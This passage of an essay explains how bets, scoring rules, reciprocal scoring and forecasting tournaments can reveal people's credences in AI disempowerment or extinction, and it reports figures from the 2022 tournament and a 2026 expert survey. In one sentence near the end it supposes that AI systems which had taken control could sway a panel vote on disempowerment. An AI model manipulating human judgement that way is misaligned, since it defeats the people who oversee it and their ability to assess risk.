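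These methods assume that a prize is worth the same in a given state whether the machine or real events bring that state about. This is harder to ensure for disempowerment than for a coin toss, because humans could lose control in many ways. Suppose she thinks comfortable and harsh captivity would then be equally likely. A dollar would be worth a fifth as much as usual in the first and nothing in the second, so her scale factor for disempowerment overall is the average, one tenth. If the question leads her to picture only the comfortable version, she will answer as if the scale factor were one fifth, and the observer will infer odds of 1 to 8, or a credence of 11%. An interviewer can reduce this risk by explaining that the machine determines only whether humans lose control, and that her own uncertainty about how they would lose it still applies.

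Nobody can build the machine, so nobody can pay her according to her answers. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must use preferences that go beyond choices. If so, the other methods can't entirely avoid this weakness. The weakness matters most to an observer who uses bets because he distrusts what people say. A campaigner who wanted to seem more worried than she is could claim that a dollar would be worth only a hundredth as much after a loss of control, and the same bets would then imply a credence of 71%.

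If the value of money to a person varies only because they will be richer or poorer, the observer may not need the machine. Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni devised a procedure for people who will receive payments in some states, where the observer can't see those payments. As Tsakas explains, the procedure first elicits the payments and then uses standard methods to elicit the beliefs. This might suit an investor whose shares in AI companies would rise sharply if AI transformed the economy. It wouldn't suit someone who expects to be just as rich after a loss of control but to have fewer uses for the money.

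### Prizes that matter after extinction

The correction fails when money has no value in a state, as after extinction, because the observer would have to divide implied odds of zero by a scale factor of zero. He can still use an imagined lottery to learn that the scale factor is zero, since the bettor would rather have one cent if humans survive than any fortune if they don't. He then knows not to mistake her refusal to bet on extinction for disbelief, but he still doesn't know her credence.

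He might do better with a prize that she cares about for its own sake. Suppose, for simplicity, that either humans survive or AI successors replace them. She can fund a research programme that would give the successors happier lives, or give money to a hospital that will be useful only if humans survive. In the imagined lottery, with even chances, she is indifferent between funding the programme and giving $1 million to the hospital. In reality she is indifferent between the programme and $250,000 for the hospital. If she values hospital donations in proportion to their size, her odds on replacement are

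250,000 / 1,000,000 = 1/4

so her credence is 20%. She can make the real choice today, and she doesn't have to be alive to see the result.

The prizes have to be chosen carefully because research on the welfare of AI systems could also help systems that exist alongside humans, which would make the programme attractive for reasons unrelated to replacement. The respondent must also think the research equally likely to succeed in both questions. If she assumes it will succeed in the imagined lottery but gives it an even chance in reality, the observer will infer too low a credence.

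Whether the method works depends on her values. Someone who sees AI successors as a kind of offspring, as Richard Sutton suggests we could, would care how their lives go. Someone who shares Bernard Williams's loyalty to humanity may not, and the observer is then back to a scale factor of zero. For extinction without successors, the observer would need a prize such as the survival of a coral reef, and she may not care about the reef enough to say consistently how many hospital beds it is worth.

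### Influence over the event

In 1961, Jacques Drèze realised that moral hazard, where people can affect the events they bet on, might help to reveal their beliefs. Decision theorists usually assume that people have no such influence. Drèze concluded that we can define a person's probability for an event precisely only when she chooses that probability herself. Baccelli notes that Drèze openly acknowledged how paradoxical this sounded.

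To see how influence could help, suppose one bet gives the woman no reason to take precautions against disempowerment, so her credence in it stays at 20%. Another bet gives her a reason to take some, and they lower her credence to 10%. An observer who wants to describe her with different credences has to multiply her credence in loss of control by some number a and her credence in human control by some number b, and then adjust the value of money to compensate. The new credences must add up to 1 for both bets:

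0.2a + 0.8b = 1

0.1a + 0.9b = 1

Subtracting the second line from the first gives a = b, and then both must be 1. If he had only the first bet, he could choose a = 2.5 and b = 0.625 and describe her as assigning disempowerment a probability of one half. The second bet rules this out, because 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.625 is about 0.81 rather than the required 1.

This argument needs its own assumption that the value of money within a state does not depend on which bet she has taken, although it may differ between states. Baccelli points out that without this assumption the original problem would return separately for each bet. He also assumes that she can influence the event at no cost, or at least that the cost is the same however she does it.

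With more than two states, the agent must be able to shift the probabilities in enough different ways. One of Baccelli's numerical examples uses unnamed states, which we can read as a sudden AI takeover, continued human control and a gradual loss of control. Each row of the table represents a different act.

| Act | Description | Sudden takeover | Human control | Gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
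| 1 | Original | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Alternative | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Original | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 2 | Alternative | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | Original | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| 3 | Alternative | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The alternative doubles every probability of sudden takeover and cuts every probability of gradual loss by a third. If a dollar is worth half as much after a takeover and one and a half times as much after a gradual loss, every act keeps its expected utility. Both descriptions give human control the same probability, but gradual loss is three times as likely as a takeover in the original and equally likely in the alternative. This is possible because her efforts reduce both dangers without changing the ratio between them. A campaign for AI safety in general might have this kind of effect.

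Baccelli proves that no such alternative exists if the acts include as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Sets are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. The example fails this test because the second act's original probabilities are halfway between those of the first and third. It would pass only if at least one of the three acts affected takeover and gradual loss in different proportions.

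Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* argues that Baccelli's result is incorrect because the probabilities belonging to each act are not unique, and it also criticizes Drèze's theorems. For example, suppose an act's prizes have utilities of 0, 50 and 100 in three states. Probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% give the act an expected utility of 50, but so do probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. Baccelli's argument considers alternatives that keep each state's contribution the same, whereas choices depend only on the total. If Mononen is right, an observer who relied on Baccelli's result could infer the wrong credences.

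Even if the theorem held, it would apply to few people. The head of an AI company or a minister may be able to shift the probability of disempowerment noticeably, but for almost everyone else, the rows of the table would be nearly identical.

### What a donation to AI safety reveals

People can also show concern about AI by giving money or changing careers to reduce the risk. It is tempting to treat this as evidence of their credence in disaster. If someone's donation lowers her credence in disempowerment from p to p′, however, what she gains is

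(p − p′) × (value of human control − value of disempowerment)

The donation depends on the change in probability multiplied by the stake. Suppose we measure the stake as the sum of money she would find equally valuable. Three people could then each be willing to give about $1,000:

| Credence in disempowerment | Reduction from the donation | Stake | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1 million | $1 billion | $1,000 |
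| 20% | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $1,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 million | $10 billion | $1,000 |

One person may think disempowerment is very unlikely but easy to make less likely. Another may be almost sure of it and doubt that her money will help. An observer therefore can't even rank their credences by the size of their donations. Someone who gives nothing may be an optimist or may think the cause is hopeless.

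Credence does affect the decision in another way, because it determines what the $1,000 would be worth if she saved it. If a saved dollar loses nine tenths of its value when humans lose control, its expected value is 82 cents at a credence of 20% and 19 cents at a credence of 90%. The pessimist may therefore give generously partly because she expects her savings to be worth little.

The observer could learn how much a safety researcher thinks her work reduces the risk of humans losing control by adding a stake of known size. Suppose she is offered a bonus that she will get only if humans keep control. If she thinks a piece of work lowers the risk by one in a million, the bonus must be about $1 million to make her willing to do the work for $1 less. Measuring such a small change in probability therefore requires a large bonus, and the observer still wouldn't know the initial probability.

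Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, uses influence only to find out whether a person's reported probability is too high or too low. First she reports a probability, and a payment rule designed to encourage honesty gives her some chance of winning a fixed prize. The interviewer can also take an action that everyone agrees makes one of the outcomes more likely. In Tsakas's example the action is a donation to a candidate's campaign, but for AI it could be a grant to a safety programme.

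The interviewer then offers her a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives her either both the prize and the grant or neither. The second gives her exactly one of them. Each toss gives her an even chance of the prize and an even chance of the grant, so her choice depends only on whether she prefers to get them together. If she does, the prize must be worth more to her when humans keep control, since the grant makes that more likely, and so the payment rule encouraged her to report too high a probability of human control. If she prefers to get them separately, her report was too low, and if she is indifferent, it was accurate.

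This is an economical test, because it takes one extra question and her dread of disempowerment cancels out. On AI outcomes, the obstacle is again the size of the influence. Suppose the prize is $1,000, worth a tenth as much to her after a loss of control, and the grant reduces the risk by one in a million. The difference between the two coin tosses is then worth

0.5 × (1/1,000,000) × (1,000 − 100) = $0.00045

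or less than a twentieth of a cent. She might just as well pick the option that sounds nicer. The test would work better with an imagined grant that cut the risk by five percentage points, which would raise the difference to $22.50, although she would then be answering a hypothetical question.

### What new evidence reveals

People who can't influence the future of AI still learn about it, and an observer can compare their bets before and after a piece of news. Suppose inspectors examine the leading AI systems and may raise an alarm. The woman thinks the probability of an alarm is 60% if humans are going to lose control and 20% if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, an alarm would multiply her odds that humans will lose control by the ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, which is three. If there is no alarm, her odds halve, because she thinks the probability of no alarm is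 40% if humans are going to lose control and 80% if they aren't.

| | Her odds | Her credence | Implied odds | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 0.25 | 20% | 0.025 | 2.4% |
| After an alarm | 0.75 | 43% | 0.075 | 7.0% |
| After no alarm | 0.125 | 11% | 0.0125 | 1.2% |

The implied odds are always a tenth of her own odds, so both change in the same proportion. If an alarm triples the implied odds, the observer can tell that her own odds tripled too, even without knowing the scale factor. This shows him how strongly she thinks the alarm points to disempowerment, which may be useful in itself. If two researchers bet very differently but both triple their odds after the same event, they agree about how strong that evidence is.

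This method works only if the news leaves the scale factor unchanged, and AI news can easily change it. If the alarm also convinced her that money would be a third as useful after a loss of control as she had thought, the two effects would cancel. Her bets would not change, and an observer would wrongly conclude that she had learned nothing from the alarm.

The likelihood ratio alone doesn't reveal where she started. If the scale factor were one hundredth, the same bets would mean that her credence rose from 71% to 88%. But the observer can go further if he also knows how likely she thought an alarm was. From the ratios of 3 and one half he can work out the 60% and the 20%, since no other pair of numbers fits both. If he knows that her overall probability for an alarm was 28%, he can solve

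p × 0.6 + (1 − p) × 0.2 = 0.28

and find that p is 20%.

He can't get the 28% from her bets on the alarm. She expects alarms to be more common in futures where money is worth less to her, so a dollar paid after an alarm is worth less to her on average than a dollar paid after no alarm. Her bets would imply a probability of about 21%. Putting 21% into the equation gives p = 2.4%, the same implied probability he was trying to correct.

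Jay Lu proved in 2019 that information can identify both beliefs and state-dependent utilities. In Mononen's summary, Lu uses two sets of choices that vary at random, one from before the person updates her beliefs and one from after. If the same kind of decision comes up many times, the observer can use the frequencies of her choices to infer how often she receives each kind of news, the information missing from the example. Tsakas considers this a very promising method but notes that it may need a large dataset. A doctor who decides on similar treatments every day could supply one. But humans can permanently lose control to AI only once, and a forecaster may revise her view of that a few times a year, for reasons that are never quite the same.

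### Proxies

Tsakas's own method deals with the missing number by starting from a proxy, his term for a related event whose overall probability everyone knows. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain–Barré syndrome, a neurological disease. An observer wants to know how likely she thinks he is to recover within a year. Her bets on his recovery would be misleading because extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together.

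Her husband takes part in a clinical trial of a new drug. She knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo, but not which he got. The observer asks her two questions. If her husband recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug? If he remains paralysed, how likely is it then? She says 80% and 40%. Her probability r that he recovers, averaged over drug and placebo, must satisfy

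r × 0.8 + (1 − r) × 0.4 = 0.5

which gives r = 25%. The rest follows from multiplying out:

| | Recovers | Remains paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The placebo doesn't affect his chances, so her belief if he received the placebo is the same as her belief without a trial, 0.05/0.50 = 10%.

She can answer both questions by betting. One set of bets on the drug pays only if he recovers, and the other only if he doesn't. Within each set, all the money arrives in the same state of health, so its unusual value there cancels out. Suppose she is also indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he remains paralysed. An observer who assumed that money had a constant value would infer that she gave him a 90% chance of recovery. An observer who knew that her true credence was 10% could instead work out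 the scale factor, and would find that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he remains paralysed.

Tsakas sets four conditions. Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she must not care whether he took the drug. Some result of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original belief unchanged. She must accept the announced probability of 50%. Her probability that he took the drug must also depend on whether he recovers, or nothing could be learned from her answers. With more than two states, the proxy needs at least as many possible results as there are states. Choices can sometimes show that one of the first three conditions is false, but they can never show that all three are true. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about the variable they care about with a more plausible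 one about a variable they have picked.

For AI, the proxy could be a safety measure, such as a new way of training AI systems, that developers will adopt or reject on the toss of a coin. Suppose the woman's credence in disempowerment is 20% without the measure and 10% with it. The joint probabilities are then:

| | Humans lose control | Humans keep control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure not adopted | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
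| Measure adopted | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The observer doesn't see this table. He asks how likely it is that developers rejected the measure, first supposing that humans have lost control and then supposing that they haven't. She answers 0.10/0.15, or 2/3, and 0.40/0.85, or 47%. He solves

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 0.47 = 0.5

and finds that q, her overall probability of disempowerment, is about 15%. He then works out her credence without the measure as (2/3 × 0.15)/0.5 = 20%.

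If a dollar loses nine tenths of its value when humans lose control, whether or not developers adopted the measure, the loss cancels when the two cases are compared. It would not cancel if the measure had side effects that changed the value of a dollar. For example, a long pause in AI development might leave everyone poorer, so a dollar would be worth more to the person whose beliefs are being measured, even among futures in which humans lose control. A change in training methods that nobody notices in daily life would be a better proxy.

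The method is also very sensitive to small errors. The table keeps her first answer at 2/3 and varies the second:

| Stated probability that developers rejected the measure, if humans keep control | Credence the observer recovers |
|---|---|
| 45% | 31% |
| 46% | 26% |
| 47% | 20% |
| 48% | 14% |
| 49% | 8% |
| 50% | 0% |

Few people could say whether their answer to such a question was 46% or 48%, and anyone who rounds to the nearest ten would say 50%. A less effective measure would bring the two answers even closer together. If it lowered her credence only from 20% to 19%, the correct answers would be 51.3% and 49.7%. The ideal proxy would be a measure that nearly eliminates the risk, but developers would be very unlikely to let a coin toss decide whether to use it.

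In *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), an earlier version of the work, Tsakas accepts that such interventions are often difficult or too expensive, but thinks that evidence of uncertain reliability is almost always available instead. In his example, the wife hears that a doctor has predicted her husband's recovery, and that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are worthless. The AI version would be a reassuring report about AI risk whose conclusion came from either well-informed experts or a coin toss.

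This proxy is easier to arrange, but the 50% has to be her probability after she has read the report. Suppose she thinks experts would be reassuring 90% of the time if humans will keep control and 40% of the time if they won't. Her credence in disempowerment is 20%, so she expects experts to be reassuring 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the coin toss. Reading a reassuring report therefore raises her probability that it came from experts from 50% to 62%. If the observer keeps using 50%, he will calculate that her credence in disempowerment is 80%. To correct this, he would have to know how reliable she thinks experts are.

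Tsakas also suggests using a gene that half of all men carry and that affects recovery. Its frequency is known from medical research on many men, but there is no comparable population of AI futures to study.

No proxy can be used with paid bets on extinction, because nobody would be left to collect on bets that pay only if humans are extinct. The main analysis in *Belief identification by proxy* assumes that there are no null states. In a footnote, Tsakas says that we can otherwise learn from a person's preferences which states she gives a positive probability, and apply the method to those. This works only if prizes matter to her in every state she considers possible. They may not matter to her if humans are extinct, and the method would then leave out extinction even if she thought it quite likely. An interviewer can still ask her to suppose that humans have died out and say how likely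 it is that developers had rejected the measure. But the interviewer would have to trust her answer without paying her for accuracy, as with a direct question about the probability of extinction.

Tsakas leaves several practical problems for later work, including biases in how people update their beliefs, people who are uncertain about their own beliefs, and the difficulty of reasoning about what one would think if something were true. These problems are likely to be worse for AI than for a clinical trial. Many people can imagine a husband's recovery in detail, but they could imagine almost anything when asked to suppose that humans have lost control.

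### People who don't maximise expected utility

All these methods assume that the person has a single credence for each state and maximises expected utility. Mononen shows that when this assumption is false, an observer can sometimes use ordinary choices to separate beliefs from values.

Suppose the woman can't settle on 20% and considers any probability of disempowerment from 10% to 30% reasonable. She judges each bet by whichever of these probabilities makes it look worst, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. As before, a dollar is worth a tenth as much to her if humans lose control. Suppose also, for now, that she thinks the two states are equally good apart from the money.

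If her winnings would leave her worse off under disempowerment than under human control, the worst case is that disempowerment is likely, so she uses 30%. She will then give up at most 4.3 cents payable under human control for an extra dollar payable under disempowerment (0.3 × 0.1/0.7). Once she has bet enough on disempowerment to be better off under it, the worst case is that it is unlikely, so she uses 10% and will give up at most 1.1 cents for the extra dollar (0.1 × 0.1/0.9).

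The observer sees her price drop suddenly when her winnings under disempowerment reach ten times her winnings under human control. The two must be worth the same to her at that point, so the scale factor is one tenth. Dividing 0.043 and 0.011 by one tenth gives odds of 0.43 and 0.11, or probabilities of 30% and 10%. The observer could not find the scale factor this way for someone who maximised expected utility and valued money in proportion to the amount, because her price would be the same throughout.

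Mononen generalises this to many other theories of choice under uncertainty. The generalisation requires the person's uncertainty to be "full-dimensional", meaning roughly that she has no settled view of the relative likelihood of any two states. Suppose she is sure that disempowerment has a probability of 20% but unsure whether it would be sudden or gradual. The observer may then be able to compare the value of money between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but not between disempowerment and human control. He would also learn nothing about extinction if no prize mattered to her in that state, because Mononen's results cover only states in which prizes affect her choices.

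Disempowerment is a further difficulty for someone who follows the maxmin rule, because her dread of it now affects her bets. If no amount of money could make life after a loss of control as good as life before it, disempowerment is always the worse state for her, so she always uses 30% and the sudden drop in price never occurs. Her bets are then indistinguishable from those of someone who maximises expected utility with a single credence, and the original problem returns. The method might work for an AI future that she considers strange but tolerable, such as one in which AI systems run the economy and humans live well.

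The range from 10% to 30% may also reflect her dislike of uncertainty. Baccelli warns that ranges inferred from choices seem to combine this dislike with the person's beliefs. She might think 20% is about right but bet cautiously because she knows she could be wrong, or she might have no opinion about which probability in the range is right.

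## Stated probabilities, scoring rules and forecasting tournaments

Most published probabilities of AI catastrophe come from asking people directly, not from bets or imagined lotteries. Savage distrusted direct questions, but the statistician Morris DeGroot, in *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970), treats the judgement that one event is at least as likely as another as basic and does not derive it from what the person would choose.

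DeGroot assumes that a person can compare any two events in this way, and that she thinks no event less likely than an impossible one. Her judgements must also fit together when events are combined. If she thinks a sudden AI takeover at least as likely as rolling a one with a die, and a gradual loss of control at least as likely as rolling a two, she must think a loss of either kind at least as likely as rolling a one or a two. A more technical condition covers infinite sequences of events. Finally, DeGroot assumes that she can compare any event with the result of spinning a pointer that is equally likely to stop anywhere on a wheel. DeGroot proves that, under these assumptions, exactly one set of probabilities matches all her judgements.

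An interviewer can find the credence of the woman who puts disempowerment at 20% by shading part of the wheel and asking her which is more likely, that humans lose control or that the pointer stops in the shaded part. He adjusts the shading until she finds them equally likely, which happens when it covers a fifth of the wheel. The value of money doesn't affect her answer, because there is no prize. Suppose he instead offered her $500 if the event she picked happened, and a dollar was worth a tenth as much to her after a loss of control. She would then be indifferent when the shading covered only 2.4% of the wheel, the same probability that her ordinary bets imply.

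But without a prize, the interviewer has to trust her to be honest and to use "likely" the way he does. Tsakas similarly starts by assuming that a person's actual belief is real but that nobody can observe it directly. A liar can satisfy all of DeGroot's conditions by answering as if she had a different credence, which is one reason researchers like to pay for accuracy.

### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule pays a forecaster an amount that depends on the probability she reports and on what happens. The rule is proper if her expected payment is highest when she reports her actual credence, and lower for any other report. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, also called the Brier score. With a maximum payment of $100 and a report of r, it pays

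100 × (1 − (1 − r)²) if the event happens

100 × (1 − r²) if it doesn't

If her credence is p, reporting r lowers her expected payment by 100 × (r − p)² compared with reporting p. The table applies the rule to the woman's 20%. The last column weights each payment by its value to her, assuming a dollar loses nine tenths of its value when humans lose control.

| Report | Paid if humans lose control | Paid if humans keep control | Expected payment | Expected value to her |
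|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | $4.80 | $99.90 | $80.90 | 80.0 |
| 10% | $19 | $99 | $83 | 79.6 |
| 20% | $36 | $96 | $84 | 77.5 |
| 30% | $51 | $91 | $83 | 73.8 |

The honest report earns her the most money, but she gets the most value from reporting 2.4%. A higher report pays her more in the state where she has little use for money and less in the other. The 2.4% is the same implied probability as before because, as Tsakas observes, scoring rules and the other standard payment schemes are all equivalent to a choice from a menu of bets.

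Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler analysed the effect of stakes in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999). They compared scoring rules with two other procedures. In one, a person chooses between a prize that depends on the event and a prize that depends on a lottery. In the other, she says what she would pay for a note that pays out if the event happens. If her utility is proportional to money, all three procedures recover her credence. If it isn't, the lottery procedure still works as long as she has no other stake in the event. Scoring rules and notes can fail even without such a stake, though the error vanishes as the payments approach zero. If her utility isn't proportional to money and she does have another stake, all three can fail.

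An investor in AI companies might expect to have $1 million if AI transforms the economy and $100,000 if it doesn't. If the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her wealth, that dollar is worth a tenth as much to her if the transformation happens. She would then do best to report a 20% credence in transformation as 2.4%, whatever she feels about AI. Making the payments smaller would not remove the distortion, because a cent would also be worth a tenth as much to her.

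People's attitudes to risk can distort the probabilities they report even when they have no stake in the outcome. According to *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, Winkler and Allan Murphy showed in 1970 that people who enjoy risk report very sharp probabilities under the quadratic rule. Caution has the opposite effect. If the woman valued a payment of x dollars at √x in both states, her best report would be 26%. Researchers can remove this distortion by paying people in chances to win a fixed prize instead of in money, but Tsakas points out that this method still relies on the prize being worth the same in every state.

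### When nobody is left to pay

When the question is whether humanity will go extinct, only the payment forecasters receive if it survives matters to them, and that payment is highest when they report a 0% chance of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely therefore has the same incentive to report 0% as someone who thinks it is impossible.

An organiser could pay part of the reward in advance, as Caplan did with his bets. For a report of 20%, the forecaster would receive $36 now and another $60 if humans survived, which has the same expected value as before (36 + 0.8 × 60 = 84). But she would then be comparing money today with money later. If a dollar on the later date is worth d dollars to her now, her best report is

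1 − d × (1 − p)

If the survival payment comes in 2040 and the discount rate is 2% a year, d is about 0.76. Her best report then rises from 20% to 39%, and someone certain that humans will survive would do best to report 24%. Most people making forecasts about 2100 today will be dead before the second payment anyway.

Organisers have therefore looked for something they can reward soon, before anyone knows whether humans will survive.

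### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with strong track records, divides them into two separate groups, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. More accurate predictions earn larger prizes. The organiser can pay within weeks, and the payment doesn't depend on what eventually happens to humanity.

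Forecasters win the prize by agreeing with each other, and they can agree on a bad answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Serious modelling would give 500 million, a quick search 100 million, and no effort at all 0. If the forecasters win only when all three answers match, each of these numbers is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing her answer alone. To rule out the low-effort answers, the argument assumes that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects the others to reach the same answer.

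This last assumption is doubtful for AI. In the mathematical version of the argument, a forecaster cares about being right with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. Her best report is a weighted average:

(α × her own estimate + π × the forecast she expects from the others) / (α + π)

If she expects other careful people to agree with her, she reports what she thinks. But suppose her credence is 20%, and she knows that the other group are sceptics whose median forecast will be about 4%. If she cares three times as much about matching them as about being right, she should report (20 + 3 × 4)/4 = 8%. An observer who took 8% for her credence would be wrong because of the other group's beliefs, even though the value of money no longer matters.

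Karger and colleagues reply to this problem that forecasters with good records have little reason to expect bias from each other. They also consider private information, such as an obscure article, which a forecaster may ignore if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Large teams help, because if each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so the organiser should keep team membership anonymous.

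An experiment with 1,284 online participants supports reciprocal scoring for ordinary questions. In early June 2021, participants forecast things like covid cases, the weather and oil prices on 30 June. Karger and colleagues offered one group $100 prizes for being closest to the outcomes (outcome scoring). They offered a second group the same prizes for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments (reciprocal scoring). They told a third group that accuracy would not be scored. The median participant's error was below the unscored group's average error by 0.53 standard deviations with outcome scoring, 0.52 with reciprocal scoring and 0.34 with no scoring. On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than outcome scoring (0.51 against 0.61).

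The superforecasters on that panel were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. Participants who tried to guess the panel's answers therefore had good reason to guess the truth. No panel forecasting extinction can have that incentive, so we can learn much less from the experiment about how reciprocal scoring would work there.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters report one at a time, each seeing all the earlier reports. After each report, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else's pay increases with how much better her forecast matches the final one than the previous forecast did. The final forecast stands in for the truth because the final forecaster has seen the most information.

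The reward uses a logarithmic score. If the final forecast is f, a report of r scores f × ln(r) + (1 − f) × ln(1 − r), and the forecaster's best report is her expected value of f. Suppose the woman thinks later evidence has a one in four chance of pushing the final forecast to 50% and a three in four chance of pushing it down to 10%. Her expected value is 20%, which is her actual credence, so she should report that.

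The average equals her credence because she expects later forecasters to interpret evidence as she would. Srinivasan and colleagues assume a common prior, so forecasters with the same information would have the same credence. They also assume that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral, and that their pieces of information are independent given the outcome. Under these assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium. If the woman instead expects the market to end with a stubborn sceptic who reports 5%, she should report 5%, whatever she believes.

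Unlike simple matching, this scheme pays nothing if everyone repeats the same number regardless of what they know, because nobody improves on the previous forecast. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) still expresses doubt about markets that settle at their own final prices, calling such a market "a bubble without a fundamental value". It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the researchers settled at its final prices because the replications took too long. The market correctly predicted 75% of the results. However, the traders had thought that real outcomes would determine their payments, so this result is no evidence that a market would work if traders knew it would settle at its own final prices.

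### Questions that resolve sooner

Organisers can also pay for accurate answers to questions that will be resolved within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a search for such questions whose answers would change people's minds about the larger risk. An ordinary scoring rule rewards honest answers to these questions, as long as the outcome doesn't change the value of the reward. A score on a mathematics test for AI systems probably meets this condition, but a sudden boom in the world economy might not.

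The reward covers only the short-run question. Two forecasters might both give a 40% chance that AI systems will pass some test by 2030. One thinks disempowerment has a probability of 35% if they pass and 10% if they don't, so her overall credence is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 10% = 20%. The other puts these probabilities at 3.5% and 1%, which gives 2%. They will earn the same score in 2030, although the first thinks disempowerment is ten times as likely as the second does. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, defend better forecasting even if the gains turn out to be modest and confined to the next one to five years.

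A panel vote can resolve a forecasting question that no test can settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of whether more than half of its panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This avoids having to agree on a definition in advance, but forecasters then have to predict how panellists will use the term. A vote on human disempowerment might be even less reliable, since AI systems that had taken control could influence it.

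### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuasive ones. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

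| AI outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

"Extinction" here includes any fall in the population below 5,000. For extinction from all causes by 2100, superforecasters gave 1% and experts 6%.

For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave her own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say, and her score depended on those predictions. She had no reason to shift her own forecast towards the crowd, as the woman in the example did when she reported 8%. But the medians in the table therefore mostly summarise forecasts that participants were not paid for, though they had spent months on the subject.

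The participants who predicted others best gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. If skill at predicting people goes with skill at predicting the world, the lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar is cautious about this because superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and often discuss forecasts with each other. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people.

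Four months of argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when no result will soon embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Both patterns fit motivated thinking, but the first also fits an honest belief that AI will look harmless until it is very capable.

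The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long been concerned about existential risks. About half the experts dropped out.

### The figures for 2026

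The institute now surveys a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe as 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from a survey in May and June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, first supposing that AI progress up to 2030 is slow and then supposing that it is rapid. The experts' medians were:

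| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. Neither column gives anyone's overall probability, which also depends on how likely they think each scenario is. The difference between the 10% and the 12% from 2022 therefore doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The survey results also include no figure for extinction. The questions do usefully separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about how dangerous it would then be.

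The same experts gave a median probability of 62% that AI will cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70%, and members of the public 35%.

### Why an unpaid answer may be wrong

People sometimes state a probability they don't believe, for instance to fit in with worried friends. Tsakas lists several such motives from the psychological literature, including self-image, a wish to appear truthful, and "cheerleading" (using an answer to express an attitude).

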